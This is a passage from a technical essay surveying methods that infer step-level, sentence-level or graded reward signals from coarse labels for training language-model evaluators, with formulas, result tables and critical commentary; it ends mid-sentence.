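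After this training, FRACTAL chooses the most probable combination of sentence labels that agrees with the overall label, and trains a new model on those sentence labels. Suppose a response is labeled bad, meaning at least one sentence is bad, and its three sentences have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being good. Rounding would label all three good, which contradicts the overall label, so FRACTAL labels the third bad. This combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.29, higher than any other with at least one bad sentence.

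Makhija and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. MultiSpanQA asks which sentences of a passage answer a question. In AquaMuSe and WikiCatSum, the model must find the sentences of a summary that the source doesn't support, and in PRM800K the wrong steps of a solution. QA-Feedback consists of the preferences that Wu and colleagues had collected, and the task is to find irrelevant sentences. The table gives the ROC-AUC for individual sentences or steps, where 0.5 is chance:

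| Dataset | Group term only | FRACTAL | A fifth of the sentence labels | All sentence labels | FRACTAL's share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AquaMuSe | 0.747 | 0.815 | – | 0.878 | 83% |
| MultiSpanQA | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 80% |
| PRM800K | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.652 | 61% |
| WikiCatSum | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.831 | 43% |
| QA-Feedback | 0.511 | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.652 | 24% |

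On the sixth dataset, FiRA, the model rates relevance from 0 to 4. FRACTAL's average error was 0.293, close to the 0.283 achieved with full supervision.

The paper's main claim is that FRACTAL reaches up to 93% of the performance of full supervision with about a tenth of the labels. That figure is FRACTAL's ROC-AUC divided by that of full supervision. This ratio makes the method look better than it is, since random guessing would reach 68% on MultiSpanQA by the same calculation. The last column of the table counts only the improvement over chance, and by that measure the results range from good to poor.

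With similar numbers of labels, the better kind of label depended on the dataset. For WikiCatSum, FRACTAL used 45,000 labels on whole summaries, but a fifth of the sentence labels, about 42,000, worked much better. For PRM800K, 98,000 labels on whole solutions did as well as about 133,000 step labels, so each coarse label was slightly more useful there.

QA-Feedback probably had the worst result because it breaks the assumption about the rule $A$. In several of the other datasets, the overall label follows from the sentence labels by construction. In WikiCatSum, for example, a summary is bad because the researchers altered some of its sentences. But people who compare two answers, as in QA-Feedback, also care about false claims and missing information, so their preferences are not an average of the sentences' relevance. QA-Feedback's overall labels are also the most similar to the preferences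 that developers usually collect.

Some of the recovered detail came from sources other than the coarse labels. On WikiCatSum, an existing model that checks whether one text supports another scored 0.639, nearly the same as FRACTAL, without using any of the dataset's labels. That model had been trained on several datasets built for this kind of checking. Overall labels may add little when an existing model can already judge sentences well.

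Makhija and colleagues also used the sentence scores as rewards. A model trained on the inferred step scores solved 24.2% of mathematics problems, compared with 18.9% for one trained on overall rewards. For long answers, overlap with reference answers rose slightly, but Claude 3 Opus judged the answers from plain preference training more relevant for 63% of questions.

### Step rewards from two language models

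FRACTAL scores each step of a solution in isolation, although whether a step is right usually depends on the steps before it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, proposed a method that takes the order into account and needs no rule for combining scores. They define the reward of a whole response $y$ as

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

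where $\pi_\phi$ is a language model under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of its starting point, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training puts this reward into an ordinary loss for overall labels, such as binary cross-entropy. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the procedure is the same as direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

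$$r(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t,\qquad r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The developer can therefore obtain a reward $r_t$ for each step, although training used only overall labels. The reward is positive if training has made the step more probable.

Yuan and colleagues also prove what the running total $q_t=r_1+\dots+r_t$ means:

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big].$$

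The right side is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution, and it lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. The equation follows from $e^{r(y)/\beta} = \pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's completions leaves the ratio for the first $t$ steps, because the probabilities $\pi_\phi$ assigns to all possible completions add up to 1.

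The equation holds for any two language models, even if $\pi_\phi$ has learned nothing useful. It connects the step rewards to the model's own overall reward, which may be wrong for solutions unlike those in the training data. The labels also do not determine how the total is divided among the steps. Suppose training multiplies the probabilities of three steps by 1.2, 0.1 and 1.1. With $\beta=0.05$, the rewards are about 0.009, −0.115 and 0.005, and the second step looks faulty. If the factors were 0.1, 1.2 and 1.1, the total and the loss would be the same, but the first step would look faulty. The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie does not determine the division either.

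In the main experiment, an evaluator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. It then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to problems from MATH, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. Three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote these solutions. The evaluator's choices were correct 50.4% of the time on average with the DPO loss and 48.4% with cross-entropy. The team's own version of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems, reached 47.8%. Math-Shepherd labels a step by generating several completions from that point and checking how many end in the right answer, so it required about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version.

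Additional training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the average, which was 50.1% with it and 50.4% without it. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because the ones they used were generated automatically and noisy, and a different training algorithm might have made better use of them.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) deals with a similar freedom in non-mathematical text. It defines a sentence's reward as the change in a model's score when the sentence is added. If all sentences have equal weight, the intermediate scores cancel and only the score of the full response affects the loss. The method therefore gives more weight to sentences closer in meaning to the whole response. The intermediate scores then affect training, but the weights come from an assumption about which sentences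 are important, not from the labels.

### Finding the faulty step

Choosing among finished solutions is a weak test of step scores, as the near-ties in Gadetsky and colleagues' comparison suggested. ProcessBench tests them more directly. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of an evaluator's accuracy at finding the first wrong step in faulty solutions and its accuracy at reporting no error in correct ones.

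In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several evaluators from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Yuan and colleagues' method scored only 25.4 on ProcessBench with cross-entropy and 27.8 with DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores to a mismatch between training, which constrains only the sum of the step rewards, and use, which relies on each step's reward. The step rewards may therefore reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers.

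The remedy keeps the ratio of two models but trains the running average after every token to predict whether the solution will succeed. This raised the score to 39.1. Accuracy in choosing among finished solutions rose much less, from 26.3% to 28.1%, which suggests the problem had been largely hidden in that test.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, use a simpler idea. They copy the final label onto every step, so that all the steps of a failed solution count as wrong, and then try to limit the damage from the labels that are mistaken. For each step $t$, the model predicts probabilities for right, wrong and unsure, $p_t^+$, $p_t^-$ and $p_t^0$, which add up to 1. The loss is

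$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\Big[z\log(p_t^++b_tp_t^0)+(1-z)\log(p_t^-+b_tp_t^0)\Big],$$

where $z$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The switch $b_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t^0$ and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, "unsure" counts as a right answer, so the model loses little by doubting a copied label. If the switch were always on, the model could escape the loss by being unsure about everything. The last step has no "unsure" option and a larger weight $a_t$, because its correctness is most closely tied to the final answer.

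Copying a solution's label to each of its steps can work because correct steps occur in both successful and failed solutions, while wrong steps occur mostly in failed ones. Correct steps therefore get a mix of labels, and wrong steps are nearly always labeled as failures. As Emadi points out, this works only if wrong steps noticeably lower the chance of success.

Results on ProcessBench vary widely, even among evaluators that learned only from overall labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds a useful comparison, because its authors trained the same kind of 8B evaluator on mathematics data and on Skywork, another dataset:

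| Evaluator | Labels in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two models, 0.6B | final answers | 25.4 |
| Running total predicts success, 0.6B | final answers | 39.1 |
| 8B evaluator, Skywork data | overall labels | 23.7 |
| 8B evaluator, mathematics data | overall labels | 44.9 |
| FreePRM, 7B | final answers | 53.0 |
| Math-Shepherd labels, 7B | automatic step labels | 28.9 |
| PRM800K labels, 7B | human step labels | 56.5 |

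FreePRM came within 3.5 points of an evaluator trained on human step labels and did far better than one trained on automatic step labels, so bad step labels can apparently be worse than none. But the small gap may be partly luck, because FreePRM's results are rather unstable. It scored 49.1 with a fifth of its training data, 41.7 with two fifths and 46.4 with four fifths. On the hardest problems, it found the first wrong step in only 28% of faulty solutions. In the runs with a fifth of the data, most of the improvement came from the extra weight on the last step, not from the "unsure" option.

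Some of the ability to make detailed judgments also comes from the starting model. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2, almost as high as FreePRM, when they asked it to judge the steps and took a majority vote. But FreePRM's own starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 19.9 this way, so training on final answers at least made its knowledge much easier to use. For comparison, the unsupervised evaluator of Gadetsky and colleagues scored 48.

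The best evaluators, such as FARE-20B, were trained on step labels as well as overall labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that an evaluator with additional large-scale step supervision did best overall, while one trained on inferred step labels scored very low. These results don't prove that overall labels could never match step labels, because the strongest evaluators also differ in size and amount of training data.

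Jia, Fang and colleagues explain why the obvious use of multiple instance learning fails here. An error in a solution also invalidates the later steps that rely on it, so they score the first $t$ steps together instead of step $t$ alone. But the last score covers the whole solution, so a model can predict the overall label from that score alone. When they trained a model to predict the label from the maximum of these scores, it soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step.

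To prevent this, they combine the error probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$ into a weighted average,

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tp_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Steps with high error probabilities get most of the weight, but every step gets some. If $\alpha$ is very small, the rule is almost the maximum and the collapse can return. If it is large, the rule is almost a plain average, which penalises correct early steps for later mistakes. The resulting evaluator located errors better than earlier ones trained on outcomes. The theorem is less reassuring in practice, though, because a correct beginning that leads to a right answer may never reappear word for word in another solution, so the model has to generalise across similar beginnings. Final answers can also be right by luck, which violates the assumption that a solution with a wrong step has a bad label.

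A generative judge can learn to mark steps in a related way. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge writes a verdict for each step and then one for the whole solution, but only the last verdict affects its reward. The step verdicts improve if the judge reaches the right overall verdict by checking the steps. If it can guess the outcome in some other way, the reward does not keep the step verdicts accurate.

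### Dimensions from pairs of responses

Evaluation dimensions are harder to recover than errors in steps, because no simple rule connects an overall preference to dimensions such as humour, accuracy and clarity. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to find such dimensions in ordinary comparisons. They call the results Decomposed Reward Models.

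For each pair of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the method computes a difference vector, $z=e(x,y_c)-e(x,y_r)$, where $e(x,y)$ is a language model's internal representation of a prompt and a response. Principal component analysis then finds the direction $v_1$ in which these vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction $v_2$ in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$. Each one serves as a reward head, which gives a response the score $v_k\cdot e(x,y)$. A representation with 2,048 values therefore gives 2,048 heads.

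This procedure makes little use of the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. The labels can affect only the average of the difference vectors, which the derivation assumes is zero. The heads therefore mainly describe how responses differ, not which differences people prefer, and the sign of each head is arbitrary.

The theoretical argument for the method also has a gap. Luo and colleagues approximate the Bradley–Terry loss for small scores, add a penalty with weight $\lambda>0$, and find that the best head $w$ satisfies $c\,\Sigma w=2\lambda w$, which would make $w$ an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. They don't specify $c$, but it is $-1/4$ because $1-\sigma(t)\approx\tfrac12-\tfrac t4$. Since $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is $w=0$, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

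The team analysed 550,000 preference pairs and tested the first 100 heads on benchmark subsets labelled for particular attributes. They named each head after the subset on which it was most accurate. With representations from a 2B reward model, head 9 chose the more humorous response 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a single head trained on the same preferences. Picking the best of 100 heads exaggerates such results, but not by enough to explain this one, because the best of 100 heads guessing at random on about 80 test pairs would typically reach about 64%. The names are less clear-cut, because head 9 also tied for best at user-friendliness, and head 12 was best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

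The heads need a few labelled examples before they are useful for a given attribute. Luo and colleagues used 5 labelled pairs for each attribute on one benchmark and 15 on the other. Each head gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_k}$, where $\ell_k$ is its loss on those pairs. With 5 pairs, average accuracy across five attributes was as follows:

| Heads | 2B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
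| One head trained on preferences, no attribute labels | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads (better of two kinds), 5 labelled pairs | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, 5 labelled pairs | 90.0% | 93.1% |

For the 2B model, random directions achieved about seven tenths of the improvement, so most of it came from the representation and the five labelled pairs. For the 8B model, they achieved about a third, and principal components mattered more. The method needs only a handful of labels per attribute, which is impressive, but those labels are fine-grained annotation. Both models had been trained as reward models before the analysis. Principal components also worked with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, although less well.

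Even with perfect data, principal components may not match the dimensions that people use, because the components are at right angles and those dimensions are often correlated. Suppose responses differ only in helpfulness and correctness, which vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9. The first component is then the sum of the two, with 95% of the variance, and the second is their difference, so neither measures correctness alone. To measure correctness, a developer has to combine the two components in the right proportions, and needs examples labelled for correctness to find those proportions.

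## Whether continuous rewards can replace fine-grained labels

A continuous reward can rank attempts that a verdict-match reward scores equally, so it might supply some of the detail that coarse labels lack. Whether it does depends on how the reward is computed. A developer can compute it from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score, from comparisons among several sampled judgments, or from the distance between the judge's score and a person's score.

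Among continuous rewards, only the distance to a human score adds new information from humans. The judge's probabilities and sampled judgments come from its pretraining and the labels it has already seen, so they can't supply annotator opinions missing from both. The same is true of log-ratio rewards for single steps. These signals can still be useful, because a single written score leaves out much of what the judge has learned.

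### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

Just before a generative judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Normally it writes the most likely one. The expected-score readout takes the weighted average instead:

$$\hat s=\sum_k k\,p(k),$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of writing the score $k$. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5. For one answer it gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 3, 0.3 to a 2 and 0.1 to a 1. For the other it gives 0.6 to a 3, 0.3 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. It would write 3 both times, but the expected scores are 2.5 and 3.5. If the probabilities are accurate, the expected score is also the guess with the smallest average squared error.

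*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) compared the written score and the expected score from the same judge. The judge was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on about 100,000 examples scored by GPT-4 to write an analysis and a score. Across four test sets, the average correlation with the reference scores was 0.521 for the written score and 0.617 for the expected score.

They then changed the training as well. If the correct score is 1, cross-entropy gives the same penalty to a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 as to one that splits it evenly between 1 and 2. The squared error of the expected score is 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Adding this squared error to the loss raised the correlation to 0.650. About three quarters of the total improvement therefore came from the earlier change in how the score was read, which required no new labels.

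Expected scores are only as good as the probabilities used to compute them. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared expected and written scores for seven general-purpose models. Using expected scores raised the average rank correlation with human ratings for six of them, by between 0.013 and 0.051, but lowered it from 0.519 to 0.495 for Llama-3.3-70B. The team then averaged the raw values behind the score probabilities across all the layers of the network. This raised Llama's correlation to 0.569, again without labels, so the model had evidently represented quality better than its final probabilities suggested.

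These gains fit the view that labels mostly elicit abilities a model already has. But they come from using the judge better, and the readout can't correct a judge that has learned the wrong standard of quality.

### Comparing several judgments of the same pair

Sampled judgments can also turn a 0-or-1 reward into a graded one. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter judge that scores one response at a time, although its labels only recorded which of two responses was better.

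The judge reads the user's request and writes a list of criteria before seeing any response. It then scores every response against that same list, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In a preliminary test with the larger model Qwen3-Max, fixing the criteria in advance helped more when there were more responses to compare. Compared with direct scoring, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points on a benchmark with two responses per request and by 3.2 points on one with six.

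During training, the judge writes several sets of criteria for each request. For each set, it evaluates the better response $n$ times and the worse response $n$ times. Write $s_j^c$ for the score in the $j$-th evaluation of the better response and $s_k^r$ for the score in the $k$-th evaluation of the worse one. The rewards are win rates:

$$R_{\text{criteria}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[s_j^c>s_k^r],\qquad R_j=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[s_j^c>s_k^r].$$

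Each evaluation of the worse response receives a reward equal to the fraction of the better response's scores that are higher than the score it gave. An evaluation in the wrong format receives zero reward.

Suppose the better response gets scores of 7 and 6, and the worse one gets 6.5 and 5. The better response scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the 7 gets a reward of 1, and the one that gave the 6 gets 0.5, because 6 is higher than 5 but not 6.5. Training can therefore distinguish these two evaluations, although the annotator gave only one verdict.

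Each term in these sums is an ordinary verdict-match reward for one pair of evaluations. A win rate averages several of them, which makes the reward less noisy without changing what it favours. The reward also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. Scores of 10 and 0 receive the same reward as scores of 6 and 5.5, so the reward doesn't indicate to the judge whether the better response was excellent or only less bad. Hu and colleagues suggest that a small number of reliable human scores could serve as anchors.

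In the main experiment, the judge wrote four sets of criteria and evaluated each response twice per set, so each evaluation could earn only one of three rewards (0, 0.5 or 1). Training used about 5,700 pairs. Across five benchmarks, the judge averaged 77.4. The best earlier judge in the comparison that scores responses singly, which is twice as large, averaged 73.8. Averaging the new judge's scores over four judgments raised its result to 80.2. As the reward for training a chatbot, it also worked better than a similar judge without shared criteria.

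Besides coarse labels, this performance relied on Qwen3-Max, which wrote the 2,200 evaluations that the judge first learned to imitate and helped select the training pairs. On three of the benchmarks, the starting model averaged 72.8. Imitation raised this to 76.5, and reinforcement learning with win rates then raised it to 81.1. The reinforcement learning stage therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement.

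The team's tests of different sample sizes partly show whether graded rewards were the reason. With four sets of criteria and one evaluation of each response, every reward was 0 or 1, and the judge averaged 73.6. Two evaluations raised the average to 77.4, but they also gave the judge more attempts to learn from. With two sets of criteria, going from two evaluations to four increased the number of possible rewards from three to five but raised the average only from 74.1 to 74.4. More reward levels evidently don't help much by themselves.

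### Distance to a human score

*Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) trains a translation judge with a reward that includes human scores. The judge reads a source text, a reference translation and two candidate translations. It analyses the accuracy, fluency and completeness of each candidate, then scores both from 0 to 100. The paper trains Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 pairs of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations.

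The paper's subtitle describes the method as working without error annotations, which is true only of what the judge sees in training. The judge's reward depends on scores derived from such annotations. Professional translators marked individual errors in the source dataset, producing some of the most detailed labels in the field. The dataset's creators turned those marks into scores, and Tan and colleagues turned the scores into pairs, leaving out ties.

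The reward multiplies a ranking term by a closeness term. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the human scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the judge's scores, and $e_A=s_A-g_A$ and $e_B=s_B-g_B$ the errors. The penalty for an error $e$ is the Huber function, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones, so that a few badly mistaken human scores can't dominate:

$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}e^2/(2c) & \text{if } |e|\le c,\\ |e|-c/2 & \text{if } |e|>c,\end{cases}\qquad \psi=\frac12\left(\frac{\rho(e_A)}{c}+\frac{\rho(e_B)}{c}\right),$$

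with $c=5$. The full reward is

$$R=R_{\text{rank}}\,(1-\beta\psi),$$

where $R_{\text{rank}}$ is 1 if the judge puts the translations in the same order as the human scores and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the closeness term.

Suppose the human scores are 90 and 70, and the judge gives 87 and 60. The errors are 3 and 10 points, so $\rho$ is 0.9 and 7.5, and $\psi$ is (0.18 + 1.5)/2 = 0.84. The paper gives no value for $\beta$, so the table shows the reward for two possible values:

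| Judge's scores | Order | $\psi$ | Reward if $\beta=0.05$ | Reward if $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 and 72 | right | 0.08 | 0.996 | 0.98 |
| 87 and 60 | right | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 100 and 99 | right | 3.4 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 30 and 10 | right | 11.5 | 0.43 | −1.3 |
| 79 and 81 | wrong | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

By Tan and colleagues' formula, $\psi$ can exceed 19, although they state that it lies roughly between 0 and 1. It exceeds 1 whenever both scores are more than 7.5 points from the human scores. To explain why a ranking reward needs a closeness term, they describe a judge that scores two translations 100 and 99 when the human scores are 100 and 0. $\psi$ is 9.65 in that example.

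A judge can then receive a lower reward for the right order than for the wrong one, as the fourth row shows for $\beta=0.2$. To rule this out, $\beta$ must be no more than about 0.05. But then an error of 5 points in both scores lowers the reward by only 0.025, so the closeness term barely distinguishes good scores from very good ones.

On the 2022 edition of WMT, a yearly test of translation evaluators, the 7B judge trained on ranking alone agreed with the human order on 87.6% of pairs of translation systems and 52.7% of pairs of individual translations. Adding the closeness term raised these figures to 89.1% and 54.8%. The comparison is fairly clean because both versions used the same pairs and starting model. Human scores therefore helped beyond the order alone, but the judge reached most of its accuracy without them.

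Even the improvement on individual translations may not be entirely due to better judgment. Tan and colleagues note that the measure for individual translations favours evaluators with finer scores, and the closeness term was partly meant to make scores finer. Averaging several judgments also makes scores finer and needs no labels. On the 2023 test, averaging six judgments by the 7B judge raised its accuracy on individual translations from 49.9% to 53.6%, while its accuracy on systems stayed at 93.7%.

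The next table compares single judgments by Remedy-R with the judgments of other evaluators. The first figure in each cell is for systems and the second is for individual translations. MetricX learned to predict human ratings. ReMedy is a 9B version of the scalar evaluator that Tan and Monz trained on pairs made from ratings. The prompts for GPT-4 differed from year to year.

| Evaluator | WMT 2022 | WMT 2023 | WMT 2024 |
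|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy-R 7B | 89.1 / 54.8 | 93.7 / 49.9 | 85.8 / 55.4 |
| Remedy-R 14B | 88.7 / 56.0 | 92.4 / 53.6 | 87.9 / 57.2 |
| Remedy-R 32B | 91.6 / 55.2 | 94.5 / 51.5 | 85.3 / 56.2 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 89.8 / 55.6 | 94.5 / 55.2 | 84.6 / 57.6 |
| MetricX, scalar | 85.0 / 58.8 | 90.7 / 56.9 | 85.6 / 58.5 |
| ReMedy, scalar | 91.2 / 58.9 | 94.1 / 58.2 | 85.9 / 60.0 |

Remedy-R ranks translation systems about as well as the best alternatives. On individual translations, however, both scalar evaluators beat all three versions of Remedy-R every year, so writing an analysis and training with a continuous reward were not enough to match them.

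Tan and colleagues also ran stress tests with faulty translations of kinds that the training data did not deliberately include. These are the average scores out of 100 when the evaluators also saw a reference translation. XCOMET is an evaluator that learned from marked errors and from artificial faulty translations:

| Translation | Appropriate score | XCOMET | Remedy-R 7B | Remedy-R 14B | Remedy-R 32B |
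|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | near 0 | 73.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Copy of the source text | near 0 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| Fluent, but in the wrong language | near 0 | 85.7 | 43.7 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Unrelated to the source | near 0 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Right meaning in a mix of languages | moderately high | 71.8 | 60.6 | 37.6 | 46.0 |

The 32B judge handles most of these cases well, and XCOMET's results show that detailed labels do not guarantee robustness. But the 7B judge gave untranslated copies an average score of 76.9, and 90.4 without a reference. All three judge sizes used the same reward and training data, so the larger ones' robustness probably came from their starting models.

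### What pass or fail leaves undetermined

Human scores matter most when a developer needs to know how good an answer is, and not only whether it is acceptable. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out exactly what pass-or-fail verdicts leave open. In Cole's model, a judge has a hidden score $S$ for each criterion and passes the response if $S$ is above a cut-off $\tau$. Now stretch or squeeze the scores around the cut-off:

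$$S'=\tau+d\,(S-\tau),\qquad d>0.$$

Multiplying each score's distance from the cut-off by a positive $d$ moves no score across it, so every verdict stays the same. With a cut-off of 6 and $d=0.1$, scores of 2, 5, 7 and 10 become 5.6, 5.9, 6.1 and 6.4. Two responses still fail and two still pass, but the terrible response now scores only 0.8 points below the excellent one. Adding verdicts on more criteria doesn't help, because each criterion's scale can be stretched or compressed separately.

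If the hidden scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of responses that score above the pass threshold $\tau$ is $\Phi((\mu-\tau)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With a threshold of 6, a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 give a pass rate of 69%, and so do a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The second distribution is the first with every score's distance from the threshold halved. Cole proves that, for normally distributed scores, rescaling these distances is the only change that leaves all the verdict frequencies the same, including how often verdicts on different criteria agree.

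A third grade removes this ambiguity. Suppose the judge also has a lower cut-off at 4 and gives the grade "partly met" to scores between 4 and 6. Then 6.7% of responses fall below 4 in the first case and only 0.6% in the second, so the grades differ. The shares of scores below the two cut-offs also determine the whole distribution. If 6.7% of scores lie below 4 and 31% below 6, the cut-offs are 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, so one standard deviation is 2 points and the mean is 7. Adding more grades removes no further ambiguity in this model, though it can reveal changes within what used to be a single grade.

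Cole measured the size of the effect on answers to mathematics and science problems. A judge had graded each answer on seven criteria, marking each criterion as fully, partly or not met. Stretching the fitted scores for one criterion by a factor of 1.5 never changed the pass-or-fail verdicts, as the theorem guarantees. With three grades, a statistical test could detect each of the 14 stretches at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 answers. The test used the exact distributions before and after stretching, so a developer who has to estimate them would detect the stretches less often.

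The remedy also assumes fixed cut-offs, but in Cole's data they drifted noticeably as the model that wrote the answers was trained. The normal-distribution model fitted the mathematics and science answers only roughly, and failed for health questions.

Even continuous scores cannot distinguish flattery from real improvement if both raise a judge's scores on every criterion in the same proportions. Cole constructed two cases with identical grades in which the predicted accuracy of the answers differed by about 18 percentage points. Searches of real training runs found no such exact match, but only outside evidence, such as known correct answers, could rule one out.

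The same ambiguity limits what an evaluator can learn. A scalar model trained on pass-or-fail labels outputs a continuous number, but that number reflects how likely an annotator is to pass the response. Suppose annotators pass every answer about ibuprofen that contains no false claim. Answer A and a complete, well-organised answer both pass, so the labels don't train the evaluator to score them differently. Neither an expected score nor a win rate can recover the difference, unless the starting model had already learned to associate completeness and organisation with quality.

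### Training with more or fewer grades

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, compared coarse labels, graded labels and continuous scores directly. They trained models that flag unsafe images, requests and answers, using 1.5 million examples with five levels of risk. On average across 11 tests, the models had these F1 scores for detecting unsafe content:

| Training and output | F1, range over three model sizes |
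|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five levels, one level as output | 77.9–78.7 |
| Five levels, expected score as output | 79.6–80.9 |
| Five levels, added layer that models their order | 80.4–81.2 |

Graded labels added about ten points, and continuous scores added another two or three. The layer in the last row works much like Cole's model with four cut-offs. It gives each case one number $u$, and the probability that the risk exceeds level $k$ is $\sigma(u-\beta_k)$, where $\beta_k$ is the $k$-th cut-off. The training targets also give some probability to neighbouring levels, so the model isn't trained to put all its probability on one level in borderline cases.

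The ten points are an overestimate of the value of grading. To train the safe-or-unsafe version, Wang and colleagues kept only the safest and the most unsafe levels and discarded the three in between, so that version was never trained on borderline cases. A fairer baseline would have kept all the examples and labelled each one safe or unsafe. Part of the gain from continuous scores may also come from the choice of cut-off. The team picked a separate cut-off for each test, between 20 and 65 out of 100, and a model that outputs only a level allows much less adjustment.

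The team also derived the grades for requests and answers from existing safety models rather than from human annotators. They ran three models, one with three possible verdicts and two with two, and used validation data with known safe-or-unsafe labels to sort the 12 combinations of verdicts into five levels. Among requests, the share that was actually unsafe rose from 2.7% at the lowest level to 96.5% at the highest. Several coarse judgments of the same item can therefore produce a useful graded label, with disagreement marking the borderline cases.

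A continuous score can have rather few meaningful levels, even if it has many possible values. When two items' scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100, people agreed with the order 96.6% of the time. When the scores differed by less than 5 points, people agreed 34.4% of the time, saw the risks as equal 37.5% of the time, and chose the opposite order 28.1% of the time. Excluding ties, agreement was 55%, hardly better than chance.

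Finer scales can also make training worse. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. Automatic checks provided the binary labels. The judge rated its confidence in each solution, and its reward depended on how much higher it rated the correct one. On the kind of problem it had trained on, the judge averaged 56% accuracy with ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2, but only 37% with ratings from 0 to 10. On the other kind, it averaged 53% and 50%, respectively.

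Garg and colleagues suggest that many small differences in partial credit weakened the learning signal. I would not conclude much from one comparison. The run with the finer scale may have had some other problem, since its 37% result is worse than guessing between two solutions, unless the judge often gave both the same rating. But the extra levels in this reward came only from the judge's own confidence, so they added no new human information to make up for a weaker signal.

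The same paper identifies a more general danger, which is that graded rewards can lead GRPO to reinforce wrong verdicts. A wrong verdict can never score above its group's average if the reward is 0 or 1, but it can if the reward is graded. In one case, a judge preferred the incorrect solution and got a reward of −1, but GRPO reinforced the mistake because the group's average was −1.125. About 18% of attempts in an early batch were failures that training reinforced in this way.

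Garg and colleagues address this problem by comparing each attempt with the group's average or with zero, whichever is higher. With this change, the judge trained on coding problems did slightly worse on coding (65.5% instead of 67.1%) but slightly better on mathematics (61.7% instead of 60.2%). Remedy-R avoids the problem by giving every wrong order a reward of zero, as long as $\beta$ is small enough that the reward for a right order is never negative.

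### Whether finer scores lead to better choices

Developers also use evaluators to choose training examples, where ties are costly because the choice between tied answers is random. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models score the same 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats. They did not train these judges, so the study concerns the format of the output and not of the labels. The ranges are across the three judges:

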